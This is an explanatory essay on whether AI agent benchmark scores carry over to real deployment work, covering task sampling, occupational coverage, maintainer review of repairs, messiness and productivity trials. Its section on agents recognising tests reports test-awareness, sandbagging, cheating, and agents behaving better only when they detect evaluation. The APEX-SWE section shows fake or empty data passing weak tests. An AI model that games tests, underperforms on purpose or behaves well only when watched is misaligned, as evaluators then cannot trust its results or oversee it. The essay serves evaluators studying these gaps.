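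In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick found that specialists used "content validity" for six different things, including how relevant the questions are, how clearly the domain is defined and how well the questions are written. She recommended that they stop using the term. Her main argument, shared with the psychologist Samuel Messick, is that validity concerns what a score means, whereas the experts who judge a test's content look only at the questions. They may agree that a mathematics test matches the syllabus without noticing that slow readers fail it because of the reading. Fitzpatrick would call what they establish "content representativeness". She still thought it useful, since an algebra test without trigonometry is a weaker basis for claims about algebra as a whole.

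Her argument is even stronger for AI agents because, as NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond showed, people's ratings of difficulty can be a poor guide to what is hard for an AI system. Even if the firm's engineers are right that the benchmark's bug fixes look like their own, an agent's success rate may not be the same on both.

Some specialists in hiring tests set a higher standard. Fitzpatrick reports that Robert Guion accepted a test as content valid only if its scoring also resembled the way an employer evaluates the work. A benchmark scored by automated tests would not meet this standard for a firm whose maintainers read every change.

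### Is there a universe of tasks to sample?

In the late 1960s the American psychologist Wells Hively and his colleagues tried to write test questions by rule instead of by judgement. They wrote "item forms", which are templates with a rule for filling each blank. An item form for subtraction might require a three-digit number with a zero in the middle, minus a two-digit number with a larger last digit, as in 503 − 47. That description fits 3,645 questions. A pupil's score on 20 of them drawn at random estimates the share of all 3,645 that she would get right. Office benchmarks that generate ten tasks from each template use much the same method, although someone still has to decide which templates to write.

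Most tests have no such rules. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 to treating their questions as a sample anyway. She argued that a population exists only if someone could in principle list its members or state a rule that generates them, and nobody can do either for all possible test questions. Test writers also compose questions and keep only those that seem to work, rather than drawing them at random. Without a random draw, it is unclear what a margin of sampling error refers to.

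One of her critics' replies was to describe the universe by its features instead of listing its members. McDonald, in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, names Louis Guttman and Lee Cronbach's group as the heaviest users of the idea of a universe of content. Guttman's method was to write down every feature on which questions can differ and the values each feature can take. For maintenance work, two kinds of ticket, two programs and three sizes of job would give 12 combinations. Designers could then see which combinations they had missed, such as large upgrades for the ordering program. However, countless tasks fit each combination, and the list of features does not determine which ones a designer will write.

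Cronbach's group replied that a universe of questions needs only a description clear enough for people to recognise its members. The evaluator can then treat the actual questions as interchangeable with others that fit the description. A more recent article, *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, defends the idea in modest terms, arguing that one can imagine a test's makers ending up with slightly different questions.

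The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey had already separated the two steps that Kane calls generalisation and extrapolation in 1956. They compared inference to crossing a river by a bridge with an island in the middle. The evaluator can use statistics to reach the island, but she needs knowledge of the subject to cross the rest of the river.

These replies justify calculating a margin of error, provided that the evaluator does not overstate what it covers. If designers invented their tasks, generalised accuracy is the agent's average success rate on the tasks that the same people, with the same instructions and habits, might have written instead. The 58–86% interval in the maintenance example then accounts for the fact that the designers could have thought of 20 different families. Loevinger's objection still applies to anyone who uses the interval to describe performance on real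 tickets, because no real ticket had any chance of entering the benchmark.

In 1971, Cronbach suggested a way to test part of this. Two teams write separate tests from the same written description of the domain, and if the description is precise enough, people should score about the same on both. The firm could ask a benchmark's designers to do the same. With 20 families from each team, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only large differences. It would also miss anything that both teams left out because the description didn't mention it.

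### How designers chose tasks for 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how the designers chose the items. Many benchmarks combined several selection methods.

| Method | What designers do | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take items from data that are easy to obtain | 39.3% | 12.3% |
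| Targeted | Define a space of tasks and pick items from it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Select items from a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define a space of tasks and draw items from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% is the sum of the 12.3% and "another 27.0%" that used convenience sampling for some items. Elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total, so the true figure may be lower.

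Only about 76 of the 445 benchmarks therefore used any random sampling, and about 31 used it exclusively. Even for those, the results generalise only to the space the designers sampled. One benchmark of academic writing took random samples of informal text from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, so it supports conclusions about text in that database. Criterion sampling can be nearly as informative if the designers publish their rules and keep every item that satisfies them, because readers then know exactly what the benchmark leaves out. Targeted sampling can ensure that every kind of task is present, but the designers' preferences may influence which tasks they choose within each kind, as with the pollsters' quotas.

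Many benchmark designers had no larger set of tasks to draw from. They wrote at least some items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks and used language models to generate some for 31.2%. They reused items from earlier benchmarks for 42.6%, so any bias in the earlier selection carried over. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and most work since 2024. An earlier and much smaller survey by Bergman and colleagues, covering 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, found similar practices. About a third of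 the papers combined or extended existing datasets, and another large group collected data from the web. Four of the 32 claimed to be representative in some way.

### Which work agent benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues examined which work agent benchmarks cover. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Each benchmark had to place the system in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include at least some tasks that resemble real work. They then compared these tasks with all 1,016 occupations in the O*NET database.

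The researchers classified each task by field of work and by activity. The fields were O*NET's 23 job families, which divide into occupations and then into specific duties, and the activities were 41 types such as "getting information". Because many tasks in a benchmark are nearly alike, the researchers took them in batches of five and stopped when new batches added hardly any categories. This left 10,288 tasks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the instructions for each task and the list of categories, and had it name every category that applied. It named at least one valid field for 91.2% of the tasks and at least one valid activity for 95.5%.

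The paper gives two different accounts of how people checked these labels. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on fields and 89.3% on activities. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, about 850 in total, and agreed with 92% and 93% of the labels. The students graded GPT-5's labels instead of choosing categories themselves, which probably raised the agreement. Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming.

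Such errors are too small to explain the main result. Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Three other fields also consist largely of digital work, but very few benchmark tasks cover them.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
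| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is based on 19,179 examples, but the researchers classified only 10,288 tasks, so the larger number presumably counts a task once for each field it belongs to. Legal work would then have about 58 entries across all 43 benchmarks. With so few, a handful of wrong labels could noticeably change the legal share, though it would still be tiny.

Benchmark designers similarly concentrate on the activities of getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weight each occupation's workers by how important an activity is to their job, and by this measure the two activities account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Benchmarks rarely include activities that involve other people, such as coordinating and advising, although these are common in nearly every occupation.

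The concentration may matter less than it appears because, as the researchers acknowledge, an agent that programs well could write software that speeds up work in other fields, such as accounting or logistics. Their figures also measure how many tasks exist, not how much attention developers give each benchmark. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of those the researchers classified, so a different sampling rule would have produced different shares.

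### Why 56.5% coverage is a generous figure

Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the fields of work and 85.4% of the activities. They define coverage as the share of paths through the classification (for example, from a job family to an occupation to a duty) that at least one task reaches. However, the published percentages correspond to much broader categories, as 13 of the 23 job families is 56.5% and 35 of the 41 activities is 85.4%.

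On this measure, one task can be enough for a whole job family to count as covered. The researchers had access to nine projects from the Remote Labor Index, which "cover" five job families, or 21.7% of the fields. Nine projects are too few to estimate an agent's success rate across five job families. If an agent succeeds at the only legal task it attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on legal work runs from 5% to 100%.

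The measure also gives every job family the same weight, whether it employs many millions of people or a few hundred thousand. To calculate weighted coverage, an evaluator would have to multiply each category by its employment, hours or wages. It would also help to require a minimum number of independent task families before counting a category as covered. Both changes are possible with the data Wang and colleagues collected, and the minimum could only lower the coverage figure.

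Even a category with many tasks may contain only the simpler ones. The researchers used a language model to divide records of agents' work into steps, and measured a task's complexity by the number of steps. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. The measure is rough. When a language model compared pairs of tasks, it agreed with the step count about which was more complex in 82.6% of cases. Still, the counts suggest that the tasks in many other fields are all short. A high success rate on short legal tasks would be weak evidence of how well an agent could handle a lawsuit.

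### Why selection is related to success

Wang and colleagues suspect that designers favour computing because it is easy to write clear instructions for programming tasks and to check the results automatically. This limits the range of work that benchmarks cover. Tasks with clear instructions and checkable results are probably also easier for agents, in which case the benchmark score differs from the success rate on the full range of work.

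The size of this error has a simple formula. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent would succeed on a task and 0 if it would fail, and let $S$ be 1 if designers include the task and 0 if they don't. Then

$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The left side is the benchmark score minus the success rate on all tasks. This error is zero if inclusion in the benchmark is uncorrelated with success, as it is on average when tasks are drawn at random. For a given covariance, the error is larger when designers include a smaller share of the possible tasks.

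METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons explains that such correlations arise because METR, like most benchmark designers, mainly makes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This choice lowers the score below what AI systems would get on the full range of work, as does removing writing projects from the Remote Labor Index.

METR's tasks are mostly well defined and need little context, so someone can do them without already knowing a particular codebase. A firm's engineers rarely get work in that form. But such tasks are cheaper to build and run, and fairer to a human expert who has never seen the project. The note describes a trade-off between realism, diversity, and the costs of building and running a task. A designer with a limited budget will tend to give up some realism.

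Training also tends to raise scores. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many tasks that a program can score, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. As the METR author points out, any task that a program can grade could be used for this training. To keep gradable tasks from overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark designer would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard.

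*Measuring what Matters* recommends that designers keep some test items secret so that models cannot memorise the answers, but secrecy is much less effective against training on tasks of the same type. A developer that has never seen the firm's benchmark can still train its agent on thousands of bug fixes with clear reports and automated tests. The benchmark remains a fair guide if this training makes the agent better at all bug fixes, and the score becomes misleading only to the extent that the improvement is limited to tasks in that format.

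To see how the pressures combine, suppose designers consider 1,000 possible tasks. Half are self-contained and can be graded automatically. The agent would solve 80% of these but only 40% of the rest.

| Stage | Benchmark score | Success rate on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Designers keep all 1,000 tasks | 60% | 60% |
| They keep only the 500 self-contained, gradable tasks | 80% | 60% |
| They then drop 250 that an older system could solve | 64% | 60% |
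| The developer trains the agent on tasks like the remaining 250 | 80% | 64% |

When designers drop the 250 easier tasks, of which the agent would have solved 240, the score falls to within four points of the true success rate. This happens because two errors nearly cancel out, but a reader can't tell this from the score. After the training, the agent solves 40 more of the remaining tasks, which raises the score by 16 points but the success rate on all the work by only four. A reader who relied on the score would greatly overestimate the improvement.

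Dropping tasks that a particular system can solve may also distort rankings. Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, with 45 in common. If designers remove the 60 that the first agent solved, it scores zero on the remaining 40, while the second solves 15 of them and scores 37.5%. Designers can reduce this distortion by choosing tasks by how long they take people, or by using several systems to decide what to drop.

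METR's results suggest the choice of field can matter even more than any of this. Using the same method, METR found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The relation between a task's size and its difficulty may also not hold on other benchmarks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The METR author had expected price to be a reasonable guide to the hours an engineer would need, and says he does not know why there is no correlation.

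For most benchmarks, outsiders cannot calculate the total effect of these choices, because the designers don't publish the tasks they rejected. Designers who kept a record of those tasks could estimate part of the effect cheaply. In the invented example, they could draw 30 of the 500 tasks they rejected as hard to grade, have an agent attempt them and pay people to judge the results. The agent would probably succeed on about 12, or 40%. That estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that the agent's 80% success rate on gradable tasks doesn't extend to the tasks rejected as hard to grade.

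## Whether similar tasks succeed at the same rate in deployment

Even carefully selected bug fixes can give the firm the wrong success rate. The agent may find the benchmark's bug fixes easier than the firm's own, or the firm's maintainers may reject repairs that count as successes on the benchmark. To rule out both, an evaluator would ideally run one agent on matched benchmark and deployment tasks and have the same people judge all the results. Existing studies mostly vary one thing at a time, such as the judge or the clarity of the task, but this makes it easier to find the cause of a gap.

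### Maintainers who review repairs that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study that changed only how solutions to SWE-bench Verified were judged. In this 500-problem version of SWE-bench, automated tests determine whether an agent has repaired a program. METR hired four active maintainers of three of the programs to judge the repairs instead: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three programs account for 95 of the 500 problems.

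The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the program. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that failed to see whether the tests reject good repairs, and the tests did so on only one of 27 problems.

Maintainers can disagree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so METR also resubmitted 47 human repairs that the three projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%. This correction reduced the average gap between the models' test pass rates and their acceptance rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2 (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would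 still have been rejected.

The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, an observed rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of about 41%, because $(0.34 - 0.10)/(0.68 - 0.10) = 0.41$. The 68% is also uncertain, since it is based on only 47 repairs. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Both problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on whether a gap exists.

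The firm may still need the unadjusted rate. If it counts a change as successful when a maintainer accepts it, and its maintainers are as inconsistent as METR's, they will also wrongly reject some of the agent's changes. The adjusted rate is more useful for comparing the agent with human contributors, because maintainers would wrongly reject some of their work too.

METR warns against concluding that agents can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Suppose 80 of 100 repairs pass the tests and maintainers accept 40 of those at first. If the agent could fix half of the other 40 after a round of comments, maintainers would accept 60 of the 100. The firm should therefore state in its specification whether the agent may revise its work. However, the researchers made acceptance easier by telling maintainers to ignore missing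 tests, even though many projects require tests with every change.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Some changes were wordy or broke the project's style rules, some damaged other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. So the firm can't just subtract 24 points from every agent's score. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

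The gap may be larger for bigger changes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 tasks from two large projects, where the human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of these tasks, but none of the changes reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and poor code quality. The sample was small and the reviewers were METR's own staff, so this is only weak evidence that the gap grows with the size of the change.

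Benchmark designers can put part of the maintainers' standard into the tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests requirements from real code reviews, and found that many repairs that passed the functional tests violated them. This works only for requirements that a program can check, and it can't capture how reviewers react to the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change than a human's, and 21 were more willing. Stated willingness is not the same as actual decisions, but the firm's maintainers will know who wrote the code, which METR's maintainers didn't, so their acceptance rate could easily be lower.

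### Wrong data that passes every test

A benchmark's tests can even be less strict than its own instructions. APEX-SWE is a software engineering benchmark whose Integration tasks require an agent to connect cloud and business services. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, the paper that proposed the four-field record, examined whether the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks compare the data in the finished product with the source those data should come from. Two of its authors read the test code independently. The tests make this comparison fully for 12 tasks, partly for ten and not at all for three, so an agent could deliver wrong data and still pass every test in 13 of the 25 tasks.

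In one of these tasks, the agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place and format. Three deliberately faulty scripts passed all six. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row of the list, and the third uploaded the whole list with scrambled email addresses. An extra check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list caught all three. In another task, which involves archiving support tickets, a script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticketing system and uploaded a file with column headings but no tickets.

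A few classifications could be wrong, because the two authors initially disagreed on four of the 25 tasks and ran faulty scripts for only two tasks. The pattern is still plausible, because ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, whereas 11 of the other 13 produce a collection of records, which takes more effort to check. A firm whose tickets often involve tables of billing data has more reason to worry than one whose tickets mostly change a setting.

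The audit examined what the tests would accept and did not measure how agents behave. An agent that passed all 25 tasks could therefore have completed anywhere from 48% to 100% of them with correct data. The true figure may well be near 100%, since uploading the real list is usually as easy as inventing one. But an agent trained against such tests would have received the same reward for an empty archive as for a complete one.

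### Unclear tasks and missing context

The clarity of a task bears more directly on the exchangeability premise than the strictness of the judge does, because it can change what the agent produces and not just which results count as successes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of their time-horizon paper. They rated the longer tasks in METR's original suite on 16 "messiness" factors. A task gets one point for each factor present, such as an environment that changes on its own, mistakes that can't be undone, or scoring criteria that the instructions leave out.

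The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They compared the agents' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower relative to that prediction, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

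On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner half and the messier half. A benchmark of tidy tasks could therefore overestimate how often agents succeed at work and still be a fair guide to how fast they are improving. Nobody knows whether this holds for much messier work, because the suite contained none. The firm's unclear requests might score 12 for messiness, and extending the 8-point slope that far would implausibly predict a success rate more than 70 points below that of the average task.

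Kwa and colleagues point out that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. This probably exaggerates the effect, and the same factors may matter less for later models. One of their experiments also shows that intuitions about difficulty can be unreliable. They took a task in which the agent must find a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

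Context is easier to overlook than messiness because it affects how long people take. Kwa and colleagues gave three AI models real issues from one of METR's software projects, and had the project's maintainers and outside contractors work on some of them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models performed roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The models failed it in all of about 30 attempts.

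Matching tasks by length can therefore mislead. The times in METR's suite come mostly from outsiders, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. The times in the firm's log come from engineers who know the code. A ticket that takes one of them five minutes may resemble a benchmark task of 25 to 90 minutes, and the agent fails much more often on those than on five-minute benchmark tasks. The experiment covered only a handful of issues, so the factor of 5 to 18 shows that the gap can be large but is too uncertain to use for converting one time into the other.

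### Software tasks and work on a screen

Much larger differences appear between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It used published scores from nine existing benchmarks and ran no new tests. It estimated how long people need for the tasks, then worked out what time horizon would produce those scores.

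For some benchmarks, they had only one overall score for each system. One score can't determine both the horizon and $\beta$, the slope of METR's curve, so they assumed $\beta$ was 0.6, its average on METR's software tasks. With that value, the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length.

The assumption about $\beta$ introduces little error when a system solves about half the tasks. If every task takes a person two minutes, a system that solves 40% of them has a horizon of about 75 seconds if $\beta$ is 0.6 and about 47 seconds if it is 0.3. But for a system that solves 90%, the horizon would be 25 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.6 and more than five hours if it is 0.3, although the system was tested only on two-minute tasks. METR describes many of the horizons as extrapolations beyond the tested lengths and calls each estimate noisy.

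An error of that kind is unlikely to explain the whole difference between screen work and software, since the systems of early 2025 were far from solving most screen tasks. Poor tools may explain part of it. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer from screenshots, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead.

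Horizons for screen work were roughly two years behind those for software and growing about as fast. If they kept doubling every four months, they would have grown more than twentyfold between March 2025 and October 2026, so the absolute figures are out of date. The ratio between the two fields' horizons may have stayed accurate for longer. METR's tracker, last updated in May 2026, still refers readers to the 2025 comparison.

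In some fields, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. "Bug fix" may therefore be too broad a kind of task for the firm to use. Every task in METR's original suite can be solved through text commands, so a fault that someone can reproduce only by clicking through the billing program's screens belongs in a separate kind, even if the repair is a single line of code.

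### People who work with the agent

Benchmarks usually measure what an agent does alone, but many firms want to know whether it makes their engineers faster. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve roughly 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so many readers saw the two results as contradictory.

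The two results are compatible because a productivity effect depends on both the agent's success rate and, as the GDPval calculation showed, the time people spend checking and redoing its work. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a task and the agent succeeds on 60% of such tasks. She spends 10 minutes on instructions, checks the result and does the task herself if the agent has failed.

| Time to check the result | Average time with the agent | Effect |
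|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 + 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes | 35% faster |
| 30 minutes | 10 + 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 64 minutes | 7% slower |

The agent has the same success rate in both rows. Experienced developers working on their own projects also have the least to gain, because they already have the context that METR's contractors lacked.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

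By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. For example, if AI cuts the time for half of a developer's equally long tasks by 40% and makes no difference to the other half, the true average saving is 20%. If she withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure about 13%.

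An outside analysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to withhold. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so the time spent on one task was hard to define. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but it has no good estimate of how much larger.

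Neither trial tests exchangeability. To use the agent's success rate in a productivity estimate, the firm would have to measure its own checking and repair times. If it measured productivity directly, it would still not know how often the agent could close a ticket alone.

### Agents that recognise a test

An AI system can also behave differently because it notices that it is in a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Across random pairs of one evaluation and one real transcript, the best model rated the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time and people did so 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted,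 but the ability makes such behaviour possible.

Whether an agent realises it is being watched matters less for claims about ability than for claims about conduct, such as whether it stays within its permissions. An agent that can't repair a program won't become able to because someone is watching. But it could deliberately underperform, and evaluators look for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can raise a score unless evaluators catch it.

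Good conduct is easier to fake in a test, because the agent only has to refrain from what it would otherwise do. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions on 10% of tasks it takes to be real and never on tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will see violations in only 2% of runs. A record with no violations is even less informative. If 300 independent runs contain no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate. But if the agent recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in deployment, and the limit rises to about 10%. Evaluators usually don't know how many runs the agent recognised, so they can't make this correction reliably. Deployment records avoid the problem if someone checks them for violations.

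### Which gaps a better specification would remove

The firm can tell a badly specified claim from a real failure of transfer by leaving the agent's work as it is and changing only how people judge, sort or describe it. If the benchmark and deployment figures then agree, the claim was badly specified. For example, if maintainers had judged the benchmark repairs, the benchmark score would have been lower and the 24-point gap would not have appeared.

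| Finding | Newest systems behind it | Would a better specification remove the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers reject repairs that pass the tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Yes, if maintainers judge the benchmark repairs |
| Wrong data passes APEX-SWE's tests | None, as the audit covers test code | Yes, with stricter tests |
| Screen work has much shorter time horizons | Models from the first half of 2025 | Yes, if screen work is a separate kind of task |
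| Developers' speed differs from agents' success | AI tools of 2025 and early 2026 | Yes, because they are different quantities |
| Agents do worse on messier tasks | OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | Only if both sources record messiness and overlap in range |
| Agents fail tasks that insiders find quick | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | Partly, by using outsiders' times |
| Agents may behave better in tests | Models from 2025 | No |

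The messiness results are the best evidence here that success rates don't transfer to deployment. With the same judge and the same estimated task length, agents failed more often on tasks with features that are common at work. But these were all benchmark tasks. Only the experiment on METR's own software issues used real work, and it was too small to measure how far success rates fall.

Every model in these studies now has more capable successors, so the firm shouldn't apply the sizes of these gaps to a current agent. The gap between tests' and maintainers' judgements may have narrowed, since code quality improved so much between two of Anthropic's models in 2025, but *SWE-Gate* still found many unacceptable repairs in September 2026. The weaknesses in APEX-SWE's tests don't depend on the model and will remain until someone adds the missing checks. Even if a more capable agent passes all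 25 tasks, there will be the same doubt about its data in 13 of them.

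## Generalising to all deployment tasks

A vendor whose agent does well on a benchmark may claim that the agent can handle all of the firm's work, or even all office work. "All" can mean three things. A universal claim is that the agent succeeds on every task. An average claim gives one success rate across all tasks. An every-kind claim is that the agent's success rate is good enough on each kind of task.

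Suppose the firm's work consists of 40 equally common kinds of task, and two agents each succeed on 95% of the work. The first agent succeeds on 95% of the tasks of every kind. The second succeeds on every task of 38 kinds and fails on every task of the other two. Both agents satisfy the same average claim, but neither satisfies the universal claim. If "good enough" means succeeding on at least 90% of tasks, the every-kind claim is true only of the first agent.

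| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | One failure | A test of every task, or a proof that covers them all |
| Average | A clearly lower success rate in a random sample | The weights, and a random sample of all the work |
| Every kind | One kind with a clearly inadequate success rate | A complete list of kinds, and a separate sample of each |

The average claim needs the fewest tasks to test. A random sample of 400 independent tasks would estimate a 95% success rate to within about two percentage points, however many kinds of task there are. For the every-kind claim, the firm would need 29 successes in a row on one kind to be 95% confident that the agent's success rate on it is above 90%. That makes 1,160 tasks for 40 kinds, or 2,560 if the firm wants to be 95% confident about all 40 at once. Even a very good agent would often fail this test. An agent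 that succeeds 98% of the time has only a 56% chance of completing all 29 tasks on one kind. A fairer test would allow a few failures and use larger samples. The universal claim requires a failure rate of zero, which, by the rule of three, no number of successes can show.

### A museum of everything

All three claims require specifying what "all tasks" includes. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can stand for general ability, because every benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and finally opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

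Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept eight or nine, rejecting others for reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Of the ImageNet pictures whose country of origin researchers could identify, 45% came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that designers can't make a benchmark cover everything by adding more tasks or data.

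A finite set of tasks can represent a much larger one, just as a poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of 300 million if the pollster draws at random from a good list of voters. The stronger objection is that the designers of "general" benchmarks have no such list and choose tasks largely by convenience. An evaluator of AI agents could not easily obtain one either, since occupational databases, freelance marketplaces and usage logs each omit a lot of work. ImageNet and GLUE are too easy to distinguish today's leading systems, but harder tasks chosen in the same way would have the same sampling problem.

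Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions. This advice still allows some claims about average performance. A firm with a complete log of last year's tickets can estimate an agent's average success rate on all of them, but it can't estimate the average for "all office work", because nobody has a log of all office work.

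### Users change the mix

Even a perfect list of this year's tasks would go out of date, partly because of the agent itself. People give an agent more of the work it does well, and they find uses for it that nobody had planned. The weights in the deployment success rate therefore depend on the system $s$ and the time $t$:

$$R_{s,t} = \sum_x w_{s,t}(x)\,p_s(x).$$

In an invented example, an office agent writes reports and negotiates with suppliers.

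| Stage | Success on reports | Success on negotiations | Share of negotiations | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users try it on both | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Users learn what it does well | 90% | 30% | 10% | 84% |
| A better version arrives, and users trust it with more | 95% | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |

The overall success rate first rises by 24 percentage points although the agent hasn't changed. It then falls by 6.5 points although the new version is better at both kinds of work. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved and then got worse.

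New uses are harder to allow for, because there are no past results for them. If a fifth of next year's tasks are of kinds that don't exist yet, the worst-case bounds on next year's success rate are at least 20 percentage points apart, however well the evaluator measures everything else. Reynolds recommends monitoring after deployment as well as testing before it, since later users and tasks can differ from those in the tests. Monitoring can't justify a claim about average performance in advance, but it can correct the claim once the work has changed.

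### What an average can hide

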